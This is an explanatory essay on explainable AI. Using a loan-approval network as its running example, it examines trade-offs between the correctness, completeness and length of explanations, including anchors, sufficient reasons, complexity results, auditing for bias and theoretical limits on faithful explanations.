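One kind of explanation is a graph with a node for each feature and each possible decision. For example, a support arrow from income to approval means that a higher income makes the network more confident in approving, and an attack arrow from debts to approval means that debts make it less confident. The graph is correct if every arrow matches the network's behaviour, and complete if every feature that affects the decision has an arrow. A graph without arrows counts as correct because it has no arrow that could be wrong.

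One improvement is to draw every arrow that passes. For yes-or-no features, this means drawing an arrow only if switching the feature on moves the network's confidence in the same direction under every combination of the other features. With 30 features, this requires checking more than 500 million combinations for each feature. Even then, the graph can be empty. Network A would get no arrows, because a missed payment changes nothing for an applicant without other loans, and other loans change nothing for an applicant who has never missed a payment. Network B would get both arrows. The graphs therefore distinguish two networks that Shapley values could not, but the empty graph gives the applicant no information about network A.

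Potyka and colleagues identify two reasons why such a simple graph is incomplete. First, inputs can have joint effects, as in network A. In their own loan example, a university degree may help an applicant with a low income, such as a recent graduate, but make no difference to one with a high income. Second, an input's effect can change direction. Being underweight and being overweight can both be warning signs for health, so neither a support arrow nor an attack arrow from weight to illness is right. Age has the same problem if the loan network treats both very young and very old applicants as risky.

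Adding nodes can fill both gaps. A node for "no high income and a university degree" captures the joint effect, and separate nodes for age bands capture the change of direction. Choosing the bands is hard for a large neural network, because nobody knows where the effect of age changes direction. Narrow bands make the graph longer, while wide ones may hide an effect or misstate it. The bands are easier to choose for models made of many decision trees, because the trees specify the turning points.

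Adding enough detail eventually turns the graph into a copy of the network. Many neural networks can be converted exactly into such a graph, which is then both correct and complete, but Potyka and colleagues note that it may be no easier to understand than the original. They conjecture that their simple graph can be correct and complete only if each feature always pushes in one direction, whatever the values of the other features. Their paper uses small examples and reports no experiments.

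### Complete about what?

Potyka and colleagues wrote on a slide for their talk that "defining completeness is difficult". It becomes much easier once we specify the question the explanation should answer. Database researchers already define completeness relative to a query. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) gives the example of a database known to contain every film that Quentin Tarantino directed. The database can give a complete list of the films he directed, but perhaps not of those he also acted in.

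Without a specific question, an explanation has no natural place to stop. Gilpin and colleagues suggest that a why-question has been answered when nobody can keep asking why. Suppose a network refuses a loan applicant because she missed payments. Missed payments count because of the network's weights, which it learned from old loans, and some of those loans went unpaid because a factory closed. The applicant does not need this whole chain, because she asked only what in her application led to a refusal instead of an approval. An answer that gives every sufficient reason for the refusal is complete, even if it doesn't explain how the network treats other applicants.

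A complete answer to the applicant's question may not tell the auditor whether the network will ever discriminate. Darwiche and Hirth show why with a classifier that decides admissions to an academic programme. It admits Lisa for two sufficient reasons: she has good grades and passed the entrance exam, and she has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Hometown is a protected feature, which means it should not affect the outcome. The decision about Lisa is unbiased, because her grades and exam would have got her in from any town. But the classifier is biased. Good grades alone do not guarantee admission, so it must reject some applicant who has good grades but failed the exam, and it would admit that same applicant if their hometown were rich.

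A letter telling Lisa that the college admitted her because of her grades and exam result would be true but would leave out the only sign of the bias. The college could send such letters to a thousand students like her without ever mentioning hometown.

### Showing that something never happens

Even a narrow version of the auditor's question, such as whether age alone ever changes a decision, is hard to answer. He can prove that it does by finding one pair of applications that differ only in age and get different decisions. But he would have to rule out every such pair to prove that it never does.

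Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out how many questions an auditor must ask in this situation if he cannot see the model but gets truthful decisions and explanations for any application he submits. For a linear model, which decides by a weighted sum, one counterfactual is enough. The counterfactual is the nearest application with the opposite decision, and it differs from the original in proportion to the weights, so if the applicant's age is the same in both, age has no weight. For a decision tree, the auditor may in the worst case have to check every node. Both results rely on knowing the form of the model, and a neural network has no comparably simple form to exploit.

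The auditor can test any model on random pairs. If age changes the decision in none of about 3,000 pairs, he can be 95 per cent confident that it does so in fewer than one pair in a thousand. Yadav and colleagues stress that no finite number of tests gives a guarantee about cases rarer than the chosen limit. If the bank handles 100,000 applications a year and the pairs resemble them, age could still change the decision on up to a hundred applications. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million pairs.

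Collecting explanations of single decisions does not solve this problem. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) finds that an auditor who sees only decisions and their local explanations cannot check whether the explanations are accurate when the model has as many features as modern models typically do. This is mainly because each explanation applies only to a small neighbourhood of inputs. The paper concludes that the auditor needs more access, for example to the model's parameters or training data.

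The bank could rule out direct use of age, without any tests, by not giving age to the network. But the auditor asked about discrimination, which can also be indirect. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a loan model that never receives race but may use postcode as a proxy for it. The auditor would have to repeat his tests for postcode and any other input that might stand in for a protected attribute. The loan network does receive years in the present job, which could stand in for age.

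## What a higher correctness target costs in completeness

A rule such as "high income, so approved" is easier to use than a surrogate tree, but it covers only some applicants, whereas the tree has to cover all of them. Making the rule more reliable usually means that it covers fewer. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and the bank compares three rules with the network's decisions.

| The network approves applicants who have | Applicants described | Of these, approved | Correctness | Completeness |
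|---|---|---|---|---|
| a high income | 400 | 340 | 85% | 40% |
| a high income and no recent default | 300 | 285 | 95% | 30% |
| a high income, no recent default and over two years' employment | 150 | 150 | 100% | 15% |

Researchers usually measure a rule's correctness by its precision and its completeness by its coverage. Precision is the share of people meeting the rule's conditions who get the stated decision.

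Adding a condition to the rule removes errors, but it also excludes people about whom the rule was right. Requiring no recent default excludes 100 people, of whom the network refused 45 and approved 55, so the rule loses slightly more than one correct case for each error removed. Also requiring two years' employment removes the last 15 errors but excludes another 150 people, so the rule loses nine correct cases for each error removed. If the bank has only these three rules, raising its correctness target from 95 to 96 per cent halves coverage.

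### Buying coverage back with length

The bank can have 100 per cent correctness and 40 per cent coverage if it accepts a longer explanation. It keeps "high income, so approved" and adds exceptions for the 60 high-income applicants whom the network refused.

The extra length depends on what those 60 people have in common. If, for example, the 45 with a recent default all have other loans open, and the other 15 all have large debts and a new job, two short clauses would cover every exception. If they have nothing in common, the bank must list all 60 individually, and the list would not help the next applicant. For some components, mathematicians can prove that no short description captures all the exceptions.

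The trade-off is therefore between correctness, completeness and length. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, name a similar trio of precision, coverage and effort, but they define precision as how accurately people predict the model and coverage as how often people think they can make a prediction.

### Anchors: the widest rule above a threshold

The same three researchers later turned the trade-off into a search problem. In *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), the user sets the correctness target and a program looks for the rule with the widest coverage that meets it. For a component *f*, an explained input *x* and a rule *A* that is true of *x*,

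precision(*A*) = probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), for a random input *z* that satisfies *A*

coverage(*A*) = probability that a random input *z* satisfies *A*

The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Because the program can only estimate precision from samples, they require the rule to meet the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, and set δ at 0.05. The search for one approved applicant runs as follows.

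1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everyone.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of the applicant, such as a high income.
3. For each candidate, draw random applications that satisfy it, run the network on them and count how often it approves. Spend most of the samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision.
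5. If any of them is confidently above the threshold, record the one with the widest coverage.
6. Add another condition to each of the ten and repeat, dropping any candidate whose coverage is no wider than that of the recorded rule. Stop when no candidates remain.

Dropping candidates in the last step is safe because adding a condition to a rule can never widen its coverage. The search always finds an anchor, since a rule that repeats every detail of the application meets any threshold, though it applies to almost no other applicants. With a threshold of 90 per cent and only the three rules in the table to choose from, the search would return "high income and no recent default", because income alone is wrong too often and adding the employment condition would only reduce coverage.

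Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three kinds of model and three datasets. Average precision was between 93.4 and 99.7 per cent. The average coverage of a single anchor, in per cent, was much lower:

| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 28.6 | 28.4 | 16.6 |
| Income | 10.7 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Reoffending | 6.8 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

A simulated user who applied LIME's weighted sum for one case to all the others predicted the model's output for every case, but was right only 66 to 81 per cent of the time. Real people also mostly predicted the models more accurately with anchors than with LIME, although they attempted fewer predictions with anchors.

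Showing several anchors recovers some of the lost coverage but makes the explanation longer. Ribeiro and colleagues report that ten well-chosen anchors can cover about half of all cases, compared with an average of 4.8 per cent for a single anchor on the boosted trees in the reoffending data.

The loss of completeness also varies between decisions. One anchor in the loan data has a single condition, a credit score of 649 or less, which is enough for the model to predict a bad loan. In the income data, a model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, race, occupation and country. A bank would face the same difficulty with applicants it only just refuses, who may be the most likely to ask why.

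If the correctness target is below 100 per cent, two anchors can also contradict each other. The network might approve 95 per cent of people with a high income and refuse 95 per cent of people with a recent default, and some applicants have both. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely, but suggest alerting the user if one occurs and perhaps raising the target.

### Sufficient reasons: a threshold of 100 per cent

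Two rules that are correct for every possible input can never conflict, because an applicant who satisfied both would have to get both decisions. Sufficient reasons, the minimal sets of features that guarantee a decision, meet this standard. In symbols, a set of features *S* is sufficient for the decision on *x* if

*f*(*x*_*S*, *z*_rest) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *z*

Here the features in *S* keep the applicant's own values and the rest come from *z*.

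*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves credit for an employed 30-year-old with an income of 5,000 and a good loan history. One possible explanation is the employment and the good loan history, which together guarantee approval at any income and age. In the paper's simple method for finding such a set, a program starts with all four features and tries to drop one, say income. A solver then checks whether any income could change the decision. If none could, the program leaves income out and tries to drop age too, letting both vary. If some value could change the decision, the program puts back the feature it just dropped. After one pass through the features, the remaining set is minimal. Trying the features in another order may produce a different minimal set.

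A sufficient reason is a much stronger claim than the 100 per cent in the loan table. It means that the network never refuses anyone who meets the conditions, even someone with a combination of features that no applicant has ever had. The 100 per cent means that the network approved all 150 applicants who met the three conditions. With a sample of that size, the bank can only be 95 per cent confident that the network refuses fewer than about 2 per cent of such people.

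Solvers reach this certainty by calculating with ranges instead of single values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) shows the method on a toy network with three inputs and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), the classes score 15 and 46, so the network predicts the second class. If the first input can take any value from 0 to 1, calculating the lowest and highest result of every step gives a range of 15 to 22 for the losing class and 46 to 55 for the winning class. These ranges do not overlap, so the first input cannot change the prediction.

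Dropping features separately and then combining the results would be a mistake. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together. Network A, for example, approves an applicant who has no missed payment and no other open loans. It would still approve her if she had either one, but not if she had both. The explanation must therefore keep one of the two features.

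### Relaxing the guarantee

Full guarantees can require very long explanations. If a lender checks 100 yes-or-no criteria and approves anyone who meets at least 51, every sufficient reason for an approval lists 51 criteria, because an applicant who meets 50 listed criteria might fail all the others.

The probabilistic version replaces "every possible input" with a chosen level. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a δ-sufficient reason as a set *S* for which

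probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z*_*S* = *x*_*S*, is at least δ

This δ is the required correctness, like τ in anchors. If applicants have a 50 per cent chance of meeting each of the lender's criteria, independently of the others, 17 criteria are enough for 95 per cent correctness. Lowering the target from 100 to 95 per cent therefore shortens the explanation by two-thirds.

Anchors aim at such a level, and few of them would pass the full test. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked anchors for neural networks that classify pictures, allowing the remaining pixels to change only by a limited amount. The anchors were provably sufficient in 25 per cent of cases for handwritten digits, 17 per cent for traffic signs and 3 per cent for photographs of objects. The anchor method never offered a guarantee, and each anchor took about a second or less to compute. The researchers' own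 guaranteed explanations took from two minutes to nearly three hours on average.

### Why short guarantees are hard to find

Finding the shortest sufficient reason is difficult even for a decision tree. Bassan, Huang and Katz summarize earlier proofs that the problem is NP-hard for trees, so no method can always solve it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder still. For a network, a program must search through sets of features, and checking even one set requires confirming that no combination of values for the other features would change the prediction.

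Finding a set that is nearly the shortest is also hard in general. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study the probabilistic version for yes-or-no circuits, which are a special case of neural networks. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the shortest, where *d* is the number of features and α is any number above zero. Roughly, a fast method may return almost all the features when a few would do. For sufficient reasons that are not probabilistic, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that getting within a factor of about the square root of the number of features is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks.

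A minimal set of features, from which none can be removed without missing the target, is easier to find than the shortest set. But dropping one feature at a time can fail to find a minimal set when the target is below 100 per cent, because adding a feature can lower the probability that the network makes the same decision as well as raise it. Suppose the target is 90 per cent, and the network approves 920 of 1,000 people with a high income. Among them, it approves 170 of the 200 who are self-employed, 160 of the 200 who are over 60, and 95 of the 100 who are both. For an applicant who is both, the explanation "high income, self-employed, over 60" reaches 95 per cent. Removing self-employment lowers this to 80 per cent, and removing age lowers it to 85 per cent, so a program that drops one feature at a time keeps all three, even though high income alone reaches 92 per cent.

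Bassan, Huang and Katz report that finding a truly minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees, although finding a minimal set with a full guarantee for a tree takes polynomial time. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) therefore accepts sets from which no single feature can be removed, such as the three-feature set above. A program can find these sets in polynomial time for decision trees and several other simple classifiers.

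The problem becomes easier if the bank asks about all its applicants at once. Bassan, Huang and Katz define a global version, in which a set of features must be enough on average over everyone. Knowing more features never lowers this average, because it only splits the applicants into smaller groups that look the same on the known features. If the network approves a share *p* of a group, two random members get the same decision with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and splitting the group leaves the average of this probability the same or raises it. Dropping features one at a time therefore finds a minimal set, and Bassan et al. prove that this takes polynomial time for any black box if the average is over a fixed dataset. The result would help the engineer, who wants to know which inputs the network needs in general, more than an applicant who wants to understand a refusal.

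### The largest networks with guarantees

These proofs concern the worst case, and real networks may be easier. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) has the largest network in the recent work on guarantees, with seven layers, 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 activations, the non-linear steps that make checking difficult.

For 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, the standard kind of explanation kept 452 pixels on average and took about four hours per picture. It guaranteed that the network would give the same answer if the other pixels changed by up to a quarter of the brightness range. The solver could not show that any of the 452 pixels was needed, and kept them because it ran out of time before it could prove them irrelevant. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of explanation that marks such pixels as unknown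 and lets them vary while the solver tests the rest. This took about 74 minutes per picture and kept 457 pixels on average, 207 of which it identified as able to change the answer. These averages come from only three pictures.

Boumazouza and colleagues explained a smaller network of a more complex design, a ResNet that classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. Their approximate method certified that, on average, 241 pixels did not affect the classification as long as they changed by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. That leaves 783 pixels in the explanation, far too many for a person to use.

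The methods are getting faster. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike to make a smaller network. Any guarantee for the smaller network also holds for the original, and the merging cut computing time by 36 to 56 per cent. The methods are still far from handling language models with billions of parameters. But a loan network with six inputs needs only six checks per decision, so a bank could probably get full guarantees if its network is small.

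### Saying less to stay correct

A fourth way to avoid errors is to make the statement vaguer. "High income, so approved" is wrong about 60 people, while "A high income usually leads to approval" is true, short and applies to all 400.

A vaguer explanation is more likely to be correct, but the user can conclude less from it. Saying that a bank "usually" approves similar applicants is consistent with an approval rate of 55 per cent or 99 per cent, and an applicant deciding whether to put down a deposit on a house needs to know which it is. An auditor could hardly ever prove such a statement false. Numerical explanations can also be vague. A surrogate that predicts a risk score between 30 and 60 will be right more often than one that predicts exactly 40, but if the bank refuses anyone above 45, the range does not show whether the applicant will be refused.

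Vague statements can also add content to explanations that strict standards would leave empty. For example, the method of Potyka and colleagues gives a graph without arrows for network A. "A missed payment sometimes raises the risk score" would be correct for this network, but the applicant would not learn from it when this happens.

A hedge is still better than a rule that omits its exceptions. Gilpin and colleagues consider it fundamentally unethical to increase trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand. "Usually" at least shows the applicant that exceptions exist, and "the network approved 340 of 400 applicants like you" also shows how many. The second statement is short, exact and complete for the group, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether she would be among the 60 who were not approved.

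### When there is nothing to trade

There is no trade-off when the component is as simple as the explanation. If the network approved exactly those applicants who earn over 40,000, saying so in one sentence would be fully correct and cover every applicant.

Guarantees are also easy to check in a more realistic case, that of monotone components, where raising a given feature can only move the decision in one direction. To test whether a high income and no recent default guarantee approval, the bank sets every other feature to its least favourable value and runs the network once. If the network approves this applicant, it approves everyone else who meets the two conditions. Additive models, which have one curve per feature, also make checking easier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of checks to the logarithm of the number of features, and each check involves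 only a small network with a single input.

But a guarantee that is easy to find can still be long. The lender with 100 criteria is monotone, and each of its sufficient reasons lists 51 of them. These reasons are long because a list of features cannot express a counting rule. The sentence "the lender approves anyone who meets at least 51 of the 100 criteria" is short, fully correct and fully complete.

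### One curve or many

No single curve can show how much completeness an explanation of the loan network loses at each level of correctness. As the lender's two explanations show, the loss depends on the language of explanation, meaning the kinds of statement it may contain. At full correctness, the loss is large for lists of features but zero for statements that can express counts.

The curve also depends on the mix of inputs. In the loan table, the rule about high income and no recent default is right for 95 per cent of the people it describes. Half of them have been employed for over two years. The network approves everyone in that half and 90 per cent of the other half. If next year only a fifth of the people who meet the rule have been employed that long, the rule's correctness drops to 92 per cent, although neither the rule nor the network has changed.

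When explanations cover single decisions, each decision has its own curve, even for one network and one population. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) defines a curve that relates the number of features in an explanation to the error it allows, for one classifier, one explained input and one distribution of other inputs. At 95 per cent correctness, the explanation for an applicant far above the bank's limit may need one condition, while the explanation for one who barely passed may need nine. The bank could average these curves over its applicants, but it should also report the longest explanations, because the average would hide how long explanations are for borderline applicants.

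## Can a short explanation be fully correct?

If a lender approves anyone who meets at least 51 of 100 criteria, its decisions have a short explanation that is both correct and complete. Rudin argues in four steps that no black box worth keeping has such an explanation.

1. A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the black box, so people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. An explanation of a black box that people still need must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
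3. If it is wrong for a tenth of inputs, people cannot trust it, and so they cannot trust the black box either.
4. For high-stakes decisions, people should instead use an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough to read directly. This usually costs little or no accuracy.

### A perfect copy or a true remark

Suppose the bank's engineer discovers that the network approves exactly those applicants who earn over 40,000. This rule is a short and perfectly faithful explanation, even though the network's weights remain as unreadable as before. Rudin would count the original model as interpretable, and the bank could replace the network with the rule. A perfect short explanation therefore makes the black box redundant, but this doesn't mean that every black box lacks one. Researchers have to study each network to find out whether it has one.

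The claim that explanations must be wrong also depends on assuming that an explanation gives an answer for every input. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that replicates most of the black box's behaviour. But suppose a solver has proved that the network approves everyone with a high income, no recent default and over two years' employment. This rule is short and never wrong, although it does not apply to most applicants. Rudin has therefore shown only that a short explanation of a complicated network cannot be both fully correct and fully complete.

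A reader may learn very little from an explanation that is true but partial. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a test for this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* Before reading an explanation, a user knows what kind of model made the decision, such as a decision tree, and what it decided for one applicant. Many different trees fit that knowledge, and the explanation rules some of them out. They call the explanation informative if the remaining trees can produce fewer patterns of decisions on a random sample of other applicants than the full set could. This only has to hold for some samples that have a real chance of being drawn.

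Anchors provably fail this test if the tree can have any depth. Suppose an anchor states that the model approves 95 per cent of applicants with a high income and no recent default. For any twenty people who meet this rule, a deep enough tree can refuse all twenty by cutting out a tiny region around each of them, and still approve 95 per cent of everyone who meets the rule. We therefore can't infer anything from the anchor about how the model treats those twenty. SHAP scores also fail the test for deep trees. Both methods pass when the tree is shallow, because a shallow tree has too few branches to make so many exceptions.

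The test is strict because probabilistic information does not count. A randomly chosen person who meets the rule has a 95 per cent chance of approval, and most applicants would like to know that. A rule with a full guarantee passes the test even for deep trees, because it determines the decision for everyone it covers. Günther and colleagues nevertheless reach a conclusion close to Rudin's. They conjecture that a component has useful local explanations for all its inputs only if it is already simple.

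### The wrong tenth

The step from a 10 per cent error rate to a complete loss of trust is weaker. The bank can run both the surrogate tree and the network on each application and withhold the tree's explanation if their decisions differ. No applicant would then receive an explanation for a decision the network did not make. But comparing decisions will not catch an explanation that names the wrong features, as ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS may have done, so an applicant may still receive one.

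A black box can be trustworthy even if the explanation of it is bad. The bank can check how often the network's predictions came true on old loans without using an explanation. Explanations are useful for finding problems that such a test misses, such as a mistake in one person's file. Rudin notes that COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of questionnaires contain at least one. A defendant who cannot see how COMPAS combines the inputs cannot tell whether an error changed the score.

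### What readable models cost

However poor explanations of black boxes are, interpretable models are a good alternative only if they predict well. Rudin reports that they seldom predict badly when the data form a table with meaningful columns. A list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Companies can charge for a COMPAS score but would struggle to charge for three rules, which Rudin considers a major obstacle to using such rules. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from being able to read its models, because this exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about the data's origin. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models, which use few features.

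There is some evidence that black boxes perform better. Selbæk and Hammer's black boxes scored 0.917 against 0.900 for readable additive models, a small gain that could still affect many decisions at a large lender. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains for images, but maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability into it without losing accuracy. No readable model competes with black boxes for text. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, point out that text generation did not work well enough until large language models arrived.

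Given the evidence on accuracy, Rudin's advice is sound for a loan network with six inputs. The bank should at least train a readable model and compare its accuracy with the black box's before defending the black box. Someone who has to explain a chatbot does not have this option.

### The shortest program

Whether a network has a short perfect explanation depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the same thing. A text that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about two million bits, since no program can do much better than list the results. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount. The length of any working program is an upper limit on the complexity, but no general method can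 find the exact value.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to make the claim that explanations must be wrong exact. Write *K*(*f*) for the complexity of a black box *f*, and *K*(*g*) for that of an explanation *g*, which must also give an output for every input. For some constant *c*,

if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

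Rao calls this the complexity gap theorem. The proof is by contradiction. If *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *K*(*f*) could not be larger than *K*(*g*). That contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

The theorem is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition, and a single disagreement among billions of possible applications is enough to satisfy it. The bank also cannot find out *K*(*f*) for its own network. The size of the weights file gives an upper limit, but a much shorter program might give the same outputs, as with the engineer's sentence about incomes over 40,000.

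### Inputs that never occur

A bank would care more about the average error over its applicants. Rao claims that this average must also be above zero, for any population, if the explanation is simpler than the black box. The claim is false if some possible inputs never occur.

Suppose the network approves everyone who earns over 40,000 and refuses everyone else, as long as the stated age is between 18 and 120. No training example had an age outside that range, and for such ages the network's answers follow a patternless table that takes a million bits to write down. The network's complexity is then about a million bits. But the explanation "the network approves anyone who earns over 40,000" is correct for every applicant the bank will ever have, so the explanation's average error over those applicants is zero.

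Rao's proof goes wrong in handling this case. It replaces the black box with one that behaves simply on the inputs that never occur. It then assumes that this simpler version, plus a list of corrections, would describe the original in fewer than *K*(*f*) bits, which would be a contradiction. In the example, the corrections alone take a million bits, so there is no contradiction.

This affects Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The argument works if "error" means the error on the single worst input. For yes-or-no decisions, an explanation that is wrong about one imaginary applicant then has the same error as one that is wrong about everybody. The complexity gap theorem does not rule out meeting a regulator's demand for 95 per cent fidelity on real applications.

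Rao's own analysis of realistic data is more encouraging. A table can explain a gradually changing risk score by giving one score for each small region of inputs. If the table divides each of six inputs into ten bands, it needs a million entries. But real inputs tend to move together, as income and debts do. If applicants vary in only two independent ways, roughly a hundred entries may be enough. In general, the number of entries depends on how many independent ways the data vary, which can be far fewer than the number of inputs.

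The opposite extreme is a black box with no pattern at all. With 30 yes-or-no inputs there are about a billion combinations, and a random black box gives a billion unrelated answers. Rao's calculation implies that any explanation shorter than about 190 million bits is almost certainly wrong on at least a quarter of the combinations. (The theorem as stated wrongly extends this to explanations nearly as long as the full list of answers. An explanation that listed three-quarters of the answers and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth.) Trained networks are not random in this way. A loan network is useful only because it has learned patterns that recur across borrowers.

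### Explanation as compression

Suzuki and Wang bring in something that Rao leaves out, namely how good the model is at its task. Their result covers models that choose among outputs with certain probabilities, as language models do. Let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model gives output *y* for input *x*. They call an explanation *e* completely faithful for *x* if a fixed program can calculate from *e* the model's probability for every possible output, to any precision. They prove that

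−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log₂(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

Here *y* can be any output, but the interesting case is the correct output, for which the first term is small if the model is good. This term is 1 bit if the model gives the correct output a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if the probability is one in a thousand. |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, and *L* is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* given *x*. The constant *c* is the same for every model, input and output.

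The proof turns the explanation into a way of compressing *y*:

1. Write down *e* and mark where it ends. This takes *L*|*e*| bits plus the logarithmic term.
2. Have a fixed program read *e* and calculate the model's probabilities.
3. Use a standard coding method that gives likely outputs short codes. The code for *y* takes about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. Write it down after *e*.
4. Have the fixed program look up the code and print *y*.

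The result is a program that produces *y* from *x*, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. If the correct output is complex and the model is good, the code is short, so the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, a good model, a short explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They advise designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations are never completely faithful.

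### How much the bound forbids

For a single output the bound is weak. A program can always produce *y* by listing it, so *C*(*y*|*x*) cannot be much larger than the length of *y*. For a yes-or-no decision that length is one bit, which is too small to matter next to the constant. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "the network refuses this application with certainty" is a completely faithful explanation of a refusal because it gives all the probabilities correctly, even though the applicant learns nothing from it about why the network refused.

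Longer outputs raise the bound, but not by much. Suppose the correct answer to a question has a complexity of 5,000 bits, and a chatbot gives it a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The explanation must then supply about 4,000 bits, ignoring the constant, which is fewer than 600 characters, or one paragraph.

The bound can be higher if one explanation has to cover many inputs. The same proof works if we treat 100,000 applications as a single input and the network's 100,000 decisions as a single output. The network makes each decision with certainty, so the first term is zero. An explanation of the whole network must therefore be about as long as the shortest program that turns these applications into these decisions. If the decisions had no pattern, this would be 100,000 bits, or about 14,000 characters. For ten million patternless decisions, it would be 1.4 million characters, longer than most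 novels. But if the network follows a short rule, the bound stays low no matter how many applications we add.

It matters whether the outputs in the batch are the network's decisions or what borrowers later did. Whether people repay depends partly on luck, so the record of repayments is hard to compress. But luck also limits how well any model can predict repayment, so the first term is large even for the best possible model and may satisfy the inequality by itself. Suzuki and Wang recognise this problem and give an example where it does not arise. The only correct output in their example is one long string with no pattern. A model that always produces the string is perfect, and a completely faithful explanation of it has to contain the string in some form.

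Chatbots produce many outputs of this kind, because nobody can work out names, dates and similar facts from general rules. An explanation that let someone calculate a chatbot's answers to a million factual questions would have to contain those facts. The model's weights contain them, and Suzuki and Wang accept that the weights and code together are a completely faithful explanation. They estimate its length at 56 billion bits for a small language model with seven billion weights stored at 8 bits each. A person reading day and night at a normal speed would need about 14 years to read it.

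The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so it does not apply to one that gives a probability of 0.95 where the model gives 0.951. Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work. The inequality still applies to surrogates, because a surrogate is itself a model and its own text explains it perfectly. If the correct outputs are complex, a short surrogate must give them low probabilities. A page of rules therefore could not replace a chatbot, though a short tree might replace the loan network with little loss.

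### Scores no better than a guess

Feature attributions do not try to reproduce the model's outputs, so neither theorem limits them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a different limit, which does not depend on the explanation's length. It applies to methods that are complete (the scores add up to the right total) and linear (roughly, the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores), such as SHAP and integrated gradients. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, these methods can fail to improve on random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves, including in common tasks such as identifying features that the model should not rely on or telling people how to get a different decision.

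For example, networks A and B gave an applicant identical scores but made different decisions once she had paid off her other loans. Someone who sees only the scores and considers both networks equally likely has a 50 per cent chance of predicting the new decision, even though the scores are correct by their own definition.

The theorem shows that attribution can fail this badly, but not how often it does so for networks in use. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because running the model repeatedly can then beat many complex attribution methods. In the example, the bank needs only one run: it enters the application without the other loans and reads the decision. An applicant can do the same only if the bank gives her access to the network.

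### False but useful

Rudin, Rao and Suzuki and Wang all treat any departure from the black box as a fault. Scientists, however, accept some deliberate falsehoods in their own theories, which philosophers of science call idealizations. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it still helps people understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. The philosopher Will Fleisher applies this idea to explainable AI, arguing that an explanation that misrepresents a black box can still give people genuine understanding of it.

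Suppose the risk score rises in steps in the bank's surrogate tree but smoothly in the network. A loan officer may learn from the tree that missed payments matter most and that a high income can outweigh them. If both are true of the network, he has learned something true from a false model. The steps do no harm because he did not ask about them. But they could seriously mislead an applicant whose income is just below a step into thinking that a small raise would greatly improve her chances.

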